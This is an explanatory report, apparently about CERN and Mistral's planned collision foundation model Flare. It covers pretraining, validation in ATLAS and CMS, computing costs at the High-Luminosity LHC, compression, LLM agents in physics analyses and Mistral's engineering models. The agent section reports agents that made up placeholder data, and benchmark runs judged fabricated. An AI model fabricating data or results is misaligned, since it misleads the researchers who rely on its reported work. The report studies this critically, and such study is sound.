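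Hsu and colleagues found that pretraining made their event model, EveNet, less sensitive to such changes. In a search for unusual Higgs decays, they changed the jet energies by about 1%. The middle 68% of the pretrained network's scores varied by 0.21 times the statistical uncertainty, compared with 0.71 for the same network trained from scratch. In their top-quark measurement, the network trained from scratch varied about five times as much as the pretrained one.

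This supports the case for a shared backbone, but only for small errors that physicists already know about. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tested EveNet with a simulation that differs greatly from real data, and they note that it does not fully account for detector and theoretical uncertainties. If Flare read raw detector signals, it would need tests that start earlier in the chain, because a change in sensor charge can affect hits, tracks and everything after them.

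### Pretraining on real collisions

Pretraining on real data could prevent a backbone from learning the simulation's mistakes. The Aspen Open Jets dataset contains about 178 million real CMS jets without truth labels. Amram and colleagues used it to pretrain OmniJet-α, then fine-tuned the network to generate both ordinary simulated jets and simulated jets from top quarks.

Pretraining helped most when fewer than a million jets were available for fine-tuning. The pretrained network learned the mass of top-quark jets well from 10,000 examples, while the network trained from scratch needed about 100,000. Above a million jets, the two performed similarly, and pretraining sometimes made the results slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the token vocabulary, which they had fitted to the real jets, may have suited the simulated ones less well, or that the pretrained weights had become difficult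 to change.

The experiment shows that real jets are useful for pretraining, but not that they are better than simulated ones. Testing that would require pretraining two otherwise identical networks, one on each kind of data, and comparing them on real collisions. According to *Foundation models for high-energy physics*, it is still unknown whether pretraining on simulation harms a model that does not need labels.

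Real data also has drawbacks. More than 99% of the Aspen jets probably come from ordinary quarks and gluons, and only about 500 from Higgs bosons decaying to bottom quarks. A network can learn the positions of dead detector cells, which would help it on the same detector but could mislead it on another. Fine-tuning on simulated labels could reintroduce simulation errors. For Flare, it seems sensible to pretrain on a mixture of real and simulated data, and to calibrate with real collisions afterwards whichever data is used.

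### How a new method enters ATLAS or CMS

CERN's agreement with Mistral does not commit the experiments to using Flare. ATLAS and CMS are separate collaborations that choose their own reconstruction software, so each would have to accept the model for its own detector.

The CMS trial of learned particle flow is a good guide to how a model is checked. The developers first defined which particles the network should find, and checked that jets built from those particles agreed with the simulated truth. After training the network, they added it to the CMS software with a setting that replaces only the particle-flow step, and tested it there on separate simulated events. They also calculated new jet energy corrections for its output and ran it on a small sample of real collisions from 2024.

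The CMS Collaboration still needs to compare reprocessed collision data with simulation. Developers have not yet retuned the programs that refine electrons and muons after particle flow. They must also retrain the particle-flow network for the upgraded detector and test it on a wider range of samples. *Machine-learning based particle-flow algorithm in CMS* (2025) describes training and validation with events simulated in Pythia, so a test with Herwig would also be useful.

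A jet model would be easier to introduce than a model of the whole event. Physicists could run it alongside the existing taggers, calibrate it and let each analysis team choose which to use. A whole-event model would change the reconstructed electrons, muons and jets that nearly every analysis uses, so many groups would have to check it before the experiment could adopt it.

Flare's developers would also have to keep training events separate from those used in analyses. A network can memorise simulated jets and then perform better on them than on real ones. ATLAS avoids this by training four copies of GN2, each on three-quarters of the jets, and tagging every simulated jet with the copy that did not train on it. Four complete pretraining runs could take too much computing for Flare, so its developers would probably need to reserve a separate set of simulated events for analyses.

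A new version of the model would not automatically change published results. CMS stores its particle-flow network in a file with fixed weights, and the same event gives identical output each time on the same processor. If physicists keep the old weights, software and calibrations, they can reproduce an old analysis after a new version appears.

Changing model versions in the middle of an analysis could change which events are selected, even if the efficiency stayed the same. For example, two versions might each accept 700 out of 1,000 b-jets but agree on only 630 of them. Physicists would have to measure new scale factors, and they could not treat results from the two versions as independent if both used the same collisions. With a shared backbone, one update could require new calibrations for every task, which is a good reason to keep each version fixed for a long period of data-taking.

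If physicists found a serious flaw in an old version of the model, they would need to check every published result that used it. Results whose calibration had already corrected the error might not change. Others could need a larger uncertainty or a new analysis, especially where no sample of real data had been available to test the model.

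## Speed and computing cost at the upgraded collider

Even an accurate model is of little use to an experiment if it cannot keep up with the collisions. The LHC is switched off while engineers convert it into the High-Luminosity LHC (HL-LHC). The last beam before the shutdown circulated on 27 June 2026 (ATLAS, 2026), and CERN's *Longer term LHC schedule* (2024) puts the first beam of the upgraded machine in June 2030.

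Flare's developers have almost four years before the collider produces new collisions. Until then, they can test a model for the upgraded detectors only on simulated data. A jet model could be useful sooner, because physicists will be analysing the existing data well into the 2030s.

### What "tenfold" means

CERN wrote in its October release that the number of collisions would increase tenfold. CERN's *About the High-Luminosity LHC* explains that this compares the total over the collider's lifetime with the LHC's original design. The design target was 300 inverse femtobarns, and one inverse femtobarn corresponds to about 100 trillion collisions. The LHC delivered nearly 550 inverse femtobarns, so the new target of more than 3,000 is only about six times the data collected so far, according to CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026).

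The computing load depends on how many events the experiments process per second and how complicated each one is. *The Phase-2 Upgrade of the CMS Data Acquisition* (Badaro, Behrens and colleagues, 2021) gives the planned maximum rates for CMS, and *Phase-2 CMS L1T & Scouting* (Rekovic, 2025) still uses the same figures for the highest pile-up.

| | CMS before the upgrade (design) | CMS, pile-up 140 | CMS, pile-up 200 | ATLAS, pile-up about 200 |
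|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events per second entering the software trigger | 100,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Events per second kept | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

CMS events will also grow from about 2 to 10 megabytes each.

### Why tracking slows down so quickly

At a pile-up of 200, a CMS event contains about 100,000 hits from about 10,000 charged particles. The number of hits grows roughly in proportion to the number of collisions, but the number of ways to combine them grows much faster. A program that tried every combination of three hits would have to check 37 times as many at a pile-up of 200 as at 60.

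Real tracking software only looks for hits close to the predicted path, but the work still grows faster than the pile-up. Suppose that at a pile-up of 60, the search area in each layer contains the correct hit and an average of 0.3 stray hits. If the software follows every possibility through four layers, each starting point leads to about 1.3⁴, or 2.9, candidate tracks. At a pile-up of 200, each search area contains an average of one stray hit, so each starting point leads to about 2⁴, or 16, candidates. There are also 3.3 times as many starting points, so the total work increases about 19-fold. In practice, the increase is smaller because the software drops poor candidates early and the new tracker has finer sensors.

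ATLAS has seen this effect in its current detector. *Track and Vertex Reconstruction with the ATLAS Inner Detector* (2026) reports that processing time grows steadily up to a pile-up of 60, then rises significantly.

The CMS estimates show the same pattern. Badaro and colleagues calculated that the software trigger would need 46 times as much computing power at a pile-up of 200 as the existing system was designed for. The event rate would be 7.5 times as high, so each event would need about six times as much computing, although it would contain only 3.3 times as many collisions. Some of the extra work comes from the new detectors, which have many more channels.

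These estimates assumed the reconstruction software of 2021, which CMS has since improved. Vourliotis (2026), in *A heterogeneous and vectorized sequence for the HL-LHC full tracking reconstruction*, reports that the older tracking method would take about half of the software trigger's computing budget. Up to 80% of the starting points it used to build tracks were false. The new version makes one pass instead of several and requires at least four hits for most starting points, which reduces the false ones to under 10%. CMS timed it on simulated top-quark events with a pile-up of 200, using a 64-core AMD processor and two Nvidia T4 graphics processors (GPUs). The total trigger time fell by 9% without the GPUs and by 33% with them. By 2030, Flare would therefore have to compete with conventional software that is faster than today's.

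### Computing needs and budgets

ATLAS already uses almost a million processor cores. In *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025), the collaboration expects to need three to four times its current computing resources by the early 2030s, and ten times by the early 2040s.

A constant budget buys more computing each year as hardware improves. *JENA Computing Initiative WP2 Report* (2025) compares ATLAS's computing needs with capacity growth of 10% and 20% a year, including any budget increases. Over six years, capacity would grow by a factor of 1.8 at the lower rate and 3.0 at the higher one, so only the higher rate comes close to what ATLAS needs at the start. Over sixteen years, the lower rate gives a factor of 4.6, less than half what ATLAS needs by then. The report warns that demand could exceed capacity even if an ambitious programme of software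 improvements succeeds.

These projections are uncertain. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), prepared for the update of Europe's particle physics strategy, still had to use ATLAS and CMS projections from 2022. But in all of them, the experiments need major software improvements to stay within a flat budget. A model like Flare could help if it replaced slower programs, but it would make the computing shortage worse if the experiments ran it in addition to them.

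### Three places where a model could run

The hardware trigger, which processes data from all 40 million bunch crossings per second, has the strictest time limit. After the upgrade, the CMS trigger will have about 12.5 microseconds for each decision. Finding tracks will take up to 4 microseconds of that, according to *Real-time Track Reconstruction with FPGAs* (2026). The trigger uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular calculation.

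Only small networks fit on these chips, so a large Flare model could not run on them. Giacalone describes a jet tagger that CMS is developing for the upgraded hardware trigger. The tagger takes at most 16 particles per jet, each described by 20 numbers, and improves the selection of Higgs boson pairs that decay into four bottom quarks by roughly 15%. Wu and colleagues consider transformers impractical on standard FPGAs when decisions have to be this fast.

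The software trigger has much more time. When Badaro and colleagues wrote their paper, it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per event on average, and they expected it to take 3 to 4 seconds at the HL-LHC on the processors of that time. Events can wait in a buffer for a minute or two, so a single slow event does no harm as long as the whole computer farm keeps up on average.

Offline processing, which happens after the experiment has stored an event, has the loosest limits on speed and computing. The computers can catch up when the collider is not running, and physicists can run a computationally demanding model on selected events only. However, the computers also have to reconstruct simulated events and sometimes reprocess old data.

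The number of processors that are always busy is

N = R × t

where R is the number of events per second and t the processing time per event in seconds. At the 7,500 events per second that CMS plans to keep, a model that takes 0.1 seconds occupies 750 processors. At 0.5 seconds, it occupies 3,750. For the 10,000 events per second that ATLAS plans to keep, the numbers are 1,000 and 5,000. To process every event that enters the CMS software trigger, the model would need 100 times as many processors as for the stored events, or 75,000 at 0.1 seconds each.

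The same formula gives a rough idea of how large Flare could be. A transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token. CMS events with today's pile-up contain about 5,000 tracks and clusters, so an event with a pile-up of 200 might have 15,000. The table uses an assumed speed of 400 trillion useful operations per second for an Nvidia H100 GPU, about the same as in the earlier training estimates.

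| Parameters | Time per event | H100s for 750,000 events per second | H100s for 7,500 events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million (largest ATLAS tagger) | 0.006 s | 4,800 | 48 |
| 2.6 billion (estimate from the ATLAS scaling results) | 0.2 s | 150,000 | 1,500 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 13 s | 10 million | 100,000 |

These figures leave out the attention scores between tokens, which could at least double the times for the two smaller networks. With 1,000 tokens per event, all the times would be 15 times shorter.

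A model with a few billion parameters therefore looks feasible for offline processing, though it would need a lot of computing power. It could run in the software trigger only if an earlier step had rejected most events. A model the size of GPT-3 would be too slow for routine use in either job, but physicists could apply it to small samples of particularly interesting events.

### Measured run times

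The best measurements for a learned reconstruction method come from the CMS trial of learned particle flow, which tested a network with only 5.1 million parameters on simulated events with roughly today's pile-up.

| Method | Hardware | Time per event |
|---|---|---|
| Standard particle flow | Intel Xeon Platinum 8360Y processor | about 110 ms |
| Learned particle flow | Nvidia L4 GPU | about 20 ms |
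| Learned particle flow | one thread of an Intel Xeon Silver 4314 processor | a few seconds |

*Machine-learning based particle-flow algorithm in CMS* reports an earlier test in which the algorithm took about 40 milliseconds on one-seventh of an Nvidia A100 GPU, while the standard method took 90 milliseconds on a conventional processor.

The network is faster than the standard method only when it runs on a GPU. Standard particle flow has no complete GPU version, so part of the gain comes from the hardware. The CMS Collaboration points out that the time per event is a simplified measure, and that the number of events a whole computer can process matters more. In the L4 test, 64 parallel streams shared one GPU but used only 5–10% of its computing capacity, which leaves room for a larger network or for processing several events together. At a pile-up of 200, CMS estimates that memory would limit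 the same GPU to about 40 streams.

The network's run time also varied little between events, even those that took the standard method a long time. This is encouraging for the HL-LHC, although CMS has not yet measured the network's speed at a pile-up of 200.

Particle flow currently takes a relatively small part of offline reconstruction time, so speeding it up does not save much. If it took 5% of the total, for example, cutting it from 110 to 20 milliseconds would save about 4% of the total. To make a large difference, Flare would also have to take over tracking, which is part of the uncertain second phase.

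Many computing centres may also lack suitable hardware. CMS wants GPUs to provide half of its software trigger's processing power when the HL-LHC starts. Glushkov (2026), a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, reported that an ATLAS committee had recommended a mix of conventional processors and GPUs for the experiment's trigger farm, but his slides suggest that ATLAS will probably run reconstruction on GPUs only in the trigger. To run Flare offline, the experiments might therefore have to buy GPUs or send the events to centres that have them. Glushkov also warns that a "half-used GPU is a net loss", which is a problem for any network that leaves most of the chip idle.

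### Making a large model smaller

Lower numerical precision, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. A network with 2.6 billion parameters takes up 10.4 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, but only 2.6 gigabytes at 8 bits. A simple method replaces each weight w by

w′ = s × round(w/s)

where s is the step between allowed values. If the weights range from −1.27 to 1.27, 8 bits allow steps of 0.01, and a weight of 0.424 becomes 0.42. With 4 bits the steps are about 0.18, and the same weight becomes 0.36. Developers can reduce the damage by including the rounding during training. CMS's learned particle flow still uses full precision for everything except attention, so it has room for further savings.

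Pruning removes weights that contribute little. If a network computes 0.9a + 0.002b + 0.4c and the three inputs are of similar size, dropping the middle term hardly changes the result. On an FPGA, this frees the circuit that did the multiplication. A GPU usually gains little from setting scattered weights to zero, so developers may have to remove whole units or layers. Pruning can also make the network less accurate on rare cases, because a weight that seems useless for ordinary jets might matter for an unusual one.

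Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. For a jet tagger, a common loss is

L = −Σ<sub>k</sub> q<sub>k</sub> ln p<sub>k</sub>

where q<sub>k</sub> is the teacher's probability for jet type k and p<sub>k</sub> is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives a jet a 70% chance of being a b-jet, 25% of being a c-jet and 5% of being a light jet. A truth label would say only "b-jet", while the teacher's answer also tells the student that the jet looks a lot like a c-jet. If the student answers 60%, 30% and 10%, the loss is 0.774. It falls to its minimum of 0.746 when the student matches the teacher exactly. The teacher can also provide such answers for real collisions, but the student will copy its mistakes.

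Distillation, which CMS already uses for its CICADA trigger, looks like the most practical way for a large Flare model to influence the hardware trigger. Each student model would learn one narrow task and lose much of a foundation model's flexibility, and physicists would have to calibrate each one separately.

Sharing one backbone among analyses could also save computing time without shrinking the backbone. When Mokhtar and colleagues reused their network's internal description of each particle for later tasks, compressing it took about 300,000 operations per particle, which is negligible compared with running the network. If ten analyses can use one stored description, a model that takes 0.2 seconds per event averages 0.02 seconds per analysis. The saving disappears if each analysis fine-tunes the whole backbone, because each then has to run its own copy.

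### Who would supply the computing for training

Neither partner has said where Flare will be trained or who will pay for it. In its release, CERN mentions only the partners' "combined capabilities and resources".

Under its general AI policy, the *Strategic Framework for Artificial Intelligence* for 2026–2030, CERN plans to buy services or work with outside supercomputing centres when it lacks the necessary hardware. One possible partner is EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing initiative. The framework also prioritises scientific AI that supports the HL-LHC, which should help Flare get resources.

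CMS has already used this kind of outside help, training its particle-flow network on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. The training took eight AMD GPUs about 60 hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. Even the lower of the earlier estimates for Flare, 4,500 days on one H100, is 108,000 GPU-hours, more than 200 times as many. A large supercomputer could provide that, but CERN and Mistral would need a substantial allocation, and probably more than one to allow for test runs and failed attempts.

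## Language models and agents as another route to AI for physics

Training Flare would take a large amount of computing time, and the result is uncertain. Physicists can already subscribe to general-purpose language models, and some have used them to carry out whole collider analyses. If these models keep improving, physicists may have less need for a specialized model like Flare.

### Two meanings of "Large Physics Model"

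CERN's Large Physics Model is a single network trained on collisions. *Large Physics Models* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, January 2025) used the term much more broadly 21 months before CERN's announcement. It proposed a system of connected language models and foundation models, each specialised in one area of physics. A physicist would ask a question in ordinary language, and a program called a router would choose which models to use. One model might search the literature for explanations of an excess in LHC data while another analysed the collisions.

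In this scheme, Flare would be the component that reads collision data. Other components could cover theory. For example, *Reusable theory representations for colliders* (Das Bakshi, Hobbs and Kriesten, 2025) describes a small foundation model trained on theoretical predictions of how unknown heavy particles would alter the production of muon pairs. Nikhef understandably uses the term in this broader sense, since Sascha Caron, one of the proposal's two lead authors, heads its working group on AI.

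Caron wants physicists to take the initiative themselves. His slides, *Large Physics Models and EuCAIF as a New Scientific Instrument* (Caron, 2025), sketch a possible 2035 in which one large model covers everything from the trigger to the final result and physicists question the data through a language model, though he put question marks after most of this. His group has trained a small transformer to decide directly from tracker hits whether a top-quark event also contains a Higgs boson, and he lists interpretability, control and uncertainty estimates as unsolved problems for such networks. He also doubts that a model trained on physics papers necessarily understands physics, and is collecting difficult questions to test this.

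### The case for models built by physicists

The 2025 proposal came out of a workshop in Leiden that brought together physicists, computer scientists and philosophers of science. Barman and colleagues argue that physicists should lead the development of their own models, while acknowledging that companies have more money, computing power and AI expertise, and that physicists who use commercial models can spend their time on physics. Physicists have the detector data and simulations, and can run new experiments. If they also control the training data and the tests, they can apply their usual standards of reproducibility and peer review, and keep a model available after a company would have lost interest in it.

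The main danger is that such a model could be "dead on arrival", because commercial models improve faster than physicists can build their own. Barman and colleagues think this risk is manageable, partly because outsiders cannot easily copy the specialised data and software. They recommend building the system in parts that physicists can update separately, starting from existing open models, and seeking support from industry and from laboratories such as CERN. CERN's agreement with Mistral fits this advice, although it covers only the model for collisions.

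### What agents have done with collider data

An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists about 30 agent systems for particle physics. Most are demonstrations by individual groups.

In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first systematic tests. An agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write code to search public ATLAS data for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. It could correct its code up to five times. The researchers ran each stage 219 times.

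| Stage | Success rate | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 58% | every event received a weight of zero (41 of 93 failures) |
| Separating signal from background | 88% | the code could not find an intermediate file (13 of 25) |
| Sorting events into categories | 74% | the agent called a function incorrectly (26 of 57) |

They tested each stage separately, so a failure in one did not affect the next. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through all three stages is 0.58 × 0.88 × 0.74, or about 38%. The agent failed in 23 trials because it had made up placeholder data. The results also varied between runs with identical instructions.

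These figures are now old. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reported a clear improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4 series to GPT-5 on a simplified search for new particles. By June 2026, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues could give Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a short description of a measurement and the location of the data, and leave the rest to agents (*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, 2026). The agents chose the events, estimated the background and uncertainties, and wrote a full report, while other agents reviewed each stage. After a trial on 10% of the data, a physicist had to approve the analysis before the agents could see the complete result. An analysis took roughly 10 hours on a subscription costing about $200 a month.

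The agents reanalysed data from CMS and from ALEPH, a detector at LEP, the electron-positron collider that preceded the LHC. Moreno and colleagues could compare nine values with published ones, and eight agreed to within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low because the agents had not fully corrected for how the selection efficiency changed with the collision energy.

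Agreement can be a weak test when the uncertainty is large. For Higgs bosons that decay into tau leptons, the agents measured 1.20 ± 1.13 times the predicted rate, while CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41. The agents' result is only about one standard deviation from zero, so it is nearly as compatible with no such decays. Their first result on the full data was 0.34 ± 1.20. They then replaced an arbitrary assumption about the top-quark background with a direct measurement, which moved the result closer to the expected value. The correction was sound, but physicists normally settle such choices before they see the result, so that they cannot steer it towards the answer they expect.

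Moreno and colleagues found that the agents often noticed a weakness in their own analysis but did not fix it. The agents also produced what may be the first measurement in electron-positron collisions of the Lund jet plane, a map of how the particles in a jet split. There is no earlier result to compare it with, so the researchers present it as a candidate for others to check.

### Where agents still need a physicist

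In *Collider-Bench* (2026), Faroughy, Pang and colleagues set agents a harder and more controlled test. The agents had to reproduce predictions from four published CMS searches using only public papers and software. There were ten tasks, and each agent attempted every task three times without help. The score measures the relative error of a histogram:

d = √( Σ<sub>k</sub> (ŷ<sub>k</sub> − y<sub>k</sub>)² / Σ<sub>k</sub> y<sub>k</sub>² )

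where y<sub>k</sub> is the published number of events in bin k and ŷ<sub>k</sub> the agent's prediction. If the published numbers are 40, 20 and 10, and the agent predicts 80, 40 and 20, the shape is perfect but d is 1. To pass, an agent needed a d below 0.33, the worst score on any task by a physicist working with Claude Opus 4.7.

Even the best agents passed only some of the tasks. They were much better at getting the shape of a graph right than its absolute numbers, which depend on correctly combining the production rate, the decay probabilities and the amount of data. A mistake in combining these is hard to notice because the graph still looks reasonable. In one run, Opus 4.7 found that the simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible and corrected this, but it ran out of time and submitted numbers from the faulty version. The time limit was 2.5 hours, much less than the agents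 had in the study by Moreno and colleagues. Stronger models have appeared since.

Faroughy and colleagues also used a language model to check where the numbers came from. It classified 87% of 364 runs as genuine attempts and 6% as fabricated. Most fabrications came from small, cheap models, and almost none came from the strongest ones.

Agents seem more dependable when a physicist supervises them. *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) describes a measurement with LEP data in which agents wrote and ran the code while physicists reviewed each round and made the physics decisions. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), Gao, Jiang and colleagues had an agent reproduce a simulation study of quantum entanglement in Higgs decays at a proposed collider. The agent's four results were within about 2% of the published ones.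 The researchers told it not to use the published numbers, but nothing prevented it from reading them.

In the second part of their study, Gao and colleagues asked why the simulated detector changed the result, a question with no published answer. The agent traced the largest part of the change to a rule that rejects muons with other particles nearby. A physicist approved each change to the main analysis. Gao and colleagues did not record how much working time the agent saved, so we cannot tell from their study how much an agent would speed up such research.

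### A proof in theoretical physics

General-purpose models have advanced even further in theoretical physics. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, meaning that its equations define a consistent mathematical theory. Physicists had long assumed this but had not proved it. The theory describes gluons, which carry the strong nuclear force, without the quarks they bind together.

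A computer checked the logic of OpenAI's proof, and a committee of five outside experts then assessed whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the first formal version was slightly too weak to establish this. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

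This success makes it harder to justify a separate language model for theoretical physics. A group of universities would struggle to match a general model that can already prove such a theorem, so the "dead on arrival" risk looks greater now than it did in January 2025. A community model might still contain information that commercial models lack. Moreno and colleagues point out, for instance, that the experiments' internal reviews are not public, so agents have little information about the mistakes that experienced reviewers look for. They suggest letting existing models search those documents, which would be much cheaper than training a new model.

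### Why agents do not replace a reconstruction model

The case for a network trained on collisions is stronger, because it does a different job from a language model, which works with text. Collision data are far too large to process as text. Suppose an event at the upgraded LHC contains 15,000 tracks and clusters, and describing each one takes 30 text tokens. A billion events would then take up 450 trillion tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, processing them all with a language model would cost 450 million dollars. At its highest planned rate, CMS would record a billion events in about 37 hours.

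A collision network with 2.6 billion parameters, the size suggested by the ATLAS scaling results, would take about 0.2 seconds per event on an H100 chip, or about 56,000 hours in total. At an assumed $2 an hour, the computation would cost about $110,000.

Agents write a program to read the events, so they don't have to read each one themselves. In the study by Moreno and colleagues, the agents tested their code on about 1,000 events before running it on the full dataset. But the quality of the reconstructed data limits what such a program can do. The agents in the ATLAS, CMS and LEP studies all started from data that conventional software had reconstructed, and better analysis code usually cannot recover what that software missed.

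### How an agent could use Flare

*RooAgent* (Desai, 2026) gives a language model ready-made functions for tasks such as selecting events, drawing histograms and fitting curves. The language model chooses a function and its settings, and ordinary software does the calculation. An agent could call a reconstruction model such as Flare in the same way.

Suppose a physicist asks how often the LHC produces a Z boson together with a b-jet. The agent would call a jet-tagging function and specify the dataset, the version of Flare and the threshold. Flare would process the events and save a b-jet probability for every jet. The agent would then write code to select the events, subtract the background and calculate the rate, without reading the individual collisions itself.

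Menzo and colleagues recommend turning established methods into tested tools with fixed version numbers. Physicists then do not have to check new code for the same step in every analysis, but they still have to check that the agent uses and combines the tools correctly. For example, an agent might use Flare's b-jet probabilities but leave out the correction measured in real collisions. In the earlier example with two b-jets, this omission made the result 6% too low. Menzo and colleagues suggest attaching to each tool a machine-readable description of its input requirements and what its outputs mean. Software could then warn that the correction was missing or belonged to another version of the model. Particle physicists do not yet have a shared system of this kind.

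An agent could also fine-tune a small output layer on top of Flare for a new analysis. The test by Gendreau-Distler and colleagues included a similar task, in which the agent's code trained and ran TabPFN, the general model for tables, to separate Higgs events from background. This was the stage with the 88% success rate, though the researchers had supplied the training function.

The same ability could weaken the case for Flare. If agents can build and test a specialist network in a few hours, physicists save less work by sharing one backbone. Flare would then be useful mainly where labelled examples are scarce, or where its shared description keeps detail that particle lists omit. However, a large collection of agent-built networks would be hard to calibrate.

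### Competition for money and staff

At $200 a month, subscriptions for 1,000 physicists would cost $2.4 million a year, a large part of the roughly 4 million francs a year that Pierini hoped to receive for CERN's whole AI programme. Subscriptions bring benefits within weeks, and a laboratory can cancel them if they disappoint. Flare requires a large investment before anyone knows whether it works, but an improvement in reconstruction could benefit every analysis that uses it.

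Both approaches also need physicists who understand the detectors and can spot a plausible but wrong result. Moreno and colleagues expect agents to shift the bottleneck from writing code to having ideas and reviewing results. Every analysis by an agent adds to the reviewing, and Flare's developers would need many of the same experts to validate and calibrate their model. Agents could reduce the demand on these experts by writing code for Flare, such as programs that convert data or compare versions of the model. This is probably a safer first use than letting agents make measurements unsupervised, because developers can test the code on simulated collisions for which they know the correct answers.

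## What Mistral brings, and Arthur Mensch's case for frontier AI and open science

Mistral became known for its language models, but CERN needs a partner that can train a large network on physics data. Mistral's experience with such data is recent and comes mainly from Emmi AI, an Austrian company that Mistral agreed to buy in May 2026. It has so far produced Crashtral, a model of car crashes announced on 3 December. Emmi AI's work and Crashtral have mainly dealt with engineering problems, which differ from proton collisions in important ways.

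### The team from Emmi AI

Emmi made surrogate models, networks that imitate slow physics simulations with a small fraction of the computation. Mistral (2026) announced in *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* that Emmi's team of more than 30 researchers and engineers would join its science and applied AI teams. Johannes Brandstetter, Emmi's co-founder and former chief science officer, is now Mistral's vice-president of AI for engineering, according to *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering* (Dotson, 2026).

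Mistral bought Emmi mainly to serve industry. In *Introducing physics AI at Mistral*, Mistral (2026) names ASML, Airbus, Safran and Siemens Energy as partners and says simulating a single design can take hours or weeks. But the company also expected the acquisition to advance its "understanding of fundamental physics". The agreement with CERN fits that aim, and a successful LHC model would probably help Mistral win industrial customers too.

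Some of Emmi's research was already closer to basic physics. Mistral's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026) lists a surrogate for plasma turbulence in fusion reactors and another, NeuralDEM, for industrial processes such as fluidised-bed reactors, in which a gas keeps solid grains moving. These grains do not decay or turn into other particles, as subatomic particles can.

Mistral stresses that its physics models are not language models trained on simulation data, because their design, training goals and tests are different. This fits CERN's description of Flare.

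### How AB-UPT predicts the air flow around a car

The Emmi design most relevant to Flare is AB-UPT, short for Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer. It predicts how air flows around a car or an aircraft. A conventional program divides the surface and the surrounding air into small cells and calculates the flow in each one. Alkin, Kurle and colleagues (2025), in *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, used car simulations with 3 million cells on the surface and 45 million in the air. AB-UPT replaces the calculation with five steps:

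1. The program treats the centre of each cell as a point and turns its position into a token.
2. It selects a small set of anchor points, about 16,000 during training.
3. The anchors enter two branches, one for the surface and one for the volume of air. Some layers exchange information within a branch and others exchange it between the branches, because the shape of the car deflects the air and the air presses on the car.
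4. The surface branch predicts pressure and friction, and the volume branch predicts pressure and velocity. Training reduces the average absolute difference from the simulated values.
5. After training, the program can predict the values at any other point. That point attends only to the anchors, so the program can work through millions of points in batches.

If all 48 million points attended to one another, each layer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ attention scores. With 16,000 anchors, each layer needs at most about 7.7 × 10¹¹, or 3,000 times fewer.

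Engineers often want the total force on the car, which is a sum over the surface cells:

F = Σ<sub>i</sub> [ −(p<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>∞</sub>) n<sub>i</sub> + τ<sub>i</sub> ] A<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the pressure on cell i, p<sub>∞</sub> the pressure far from the car, n<sub>i</sub> the direction pointing straight out of the surface, τ<sub>i</sub> the friction per unit area and A<sub>i</sub> the cell's area. A forward-facing patch of 0.01 square metres with a pressure 500 pascals above normal pushes the car back with a force of 5 newtons. Small errors in opposite directions cancel in the sum, which helps explain why Alkin and colleagues obtained very accurate forces although the friction values were off by 5–6%.

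They trained the network on about 1,600 simulations, which took 13.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. An ordinary transformer that also used 16,000 tokens took 16.5 hours to train, and the network's pressure error was about 4% lower than the transformer's. *CarBench* (2025), a comparison of networks for car aerodynamics, independently re-ran AB-UPT's evaluation on another set of cars and confirmed the reported performance.

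Two of the results are relevant to Flare's plan to combine many tasks. Training on estate cars and fastbacks together lowered the pressure error by 8–10%, compared with training on each type separately for the same number of steps. But when Alkin and colleagues combined full-size cars with quarter-scale ones, training became unstable. They suspect the two sizes behave so differently that they pulled the network's weights in conflicting directions. Flare's developers could face a similar problem if they combine detectors or tasks that have too little in common.

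### How much carries over to collisions

Anchors suit smoothly varying air flow better than detector hits, because neighbouring hits may come from different particles. Using more anchors would solve only part of the problem. An event at the upgraded LHC has about 100,000 hits, roughly ten for each charged particle. If the program picked 16,000 hits at random as anchors, the chance that a ten-hit track contained none would be 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%. The network could still process that track's hits, but the hits could not exchange information directly. The saving would also be modest, with 1.6 billion scores per layer instead of 10 billion.

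Randomness causes a different problem. The same car in the same wind has the same average flow, so each training example has one right answer. Two identical pions that enter a calorimeter at the same point produce different showers. Suppose a certain cell receives 2 GeV in 30% of showers and nothing in the other 70%. For a prediction c between 0 and 2 GeV, the average absolute error is

0.7c + 0.3(2 − c) = 0.6 + 0.4c

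This is smallest when c is zero. A network trained like AB-UPT would therefore predict no energy in that cell, although the cell receives 0.6 GeV on average. Flow matching and diffusion avoid this, but they require the network to learn the whole range of possible outcomes.

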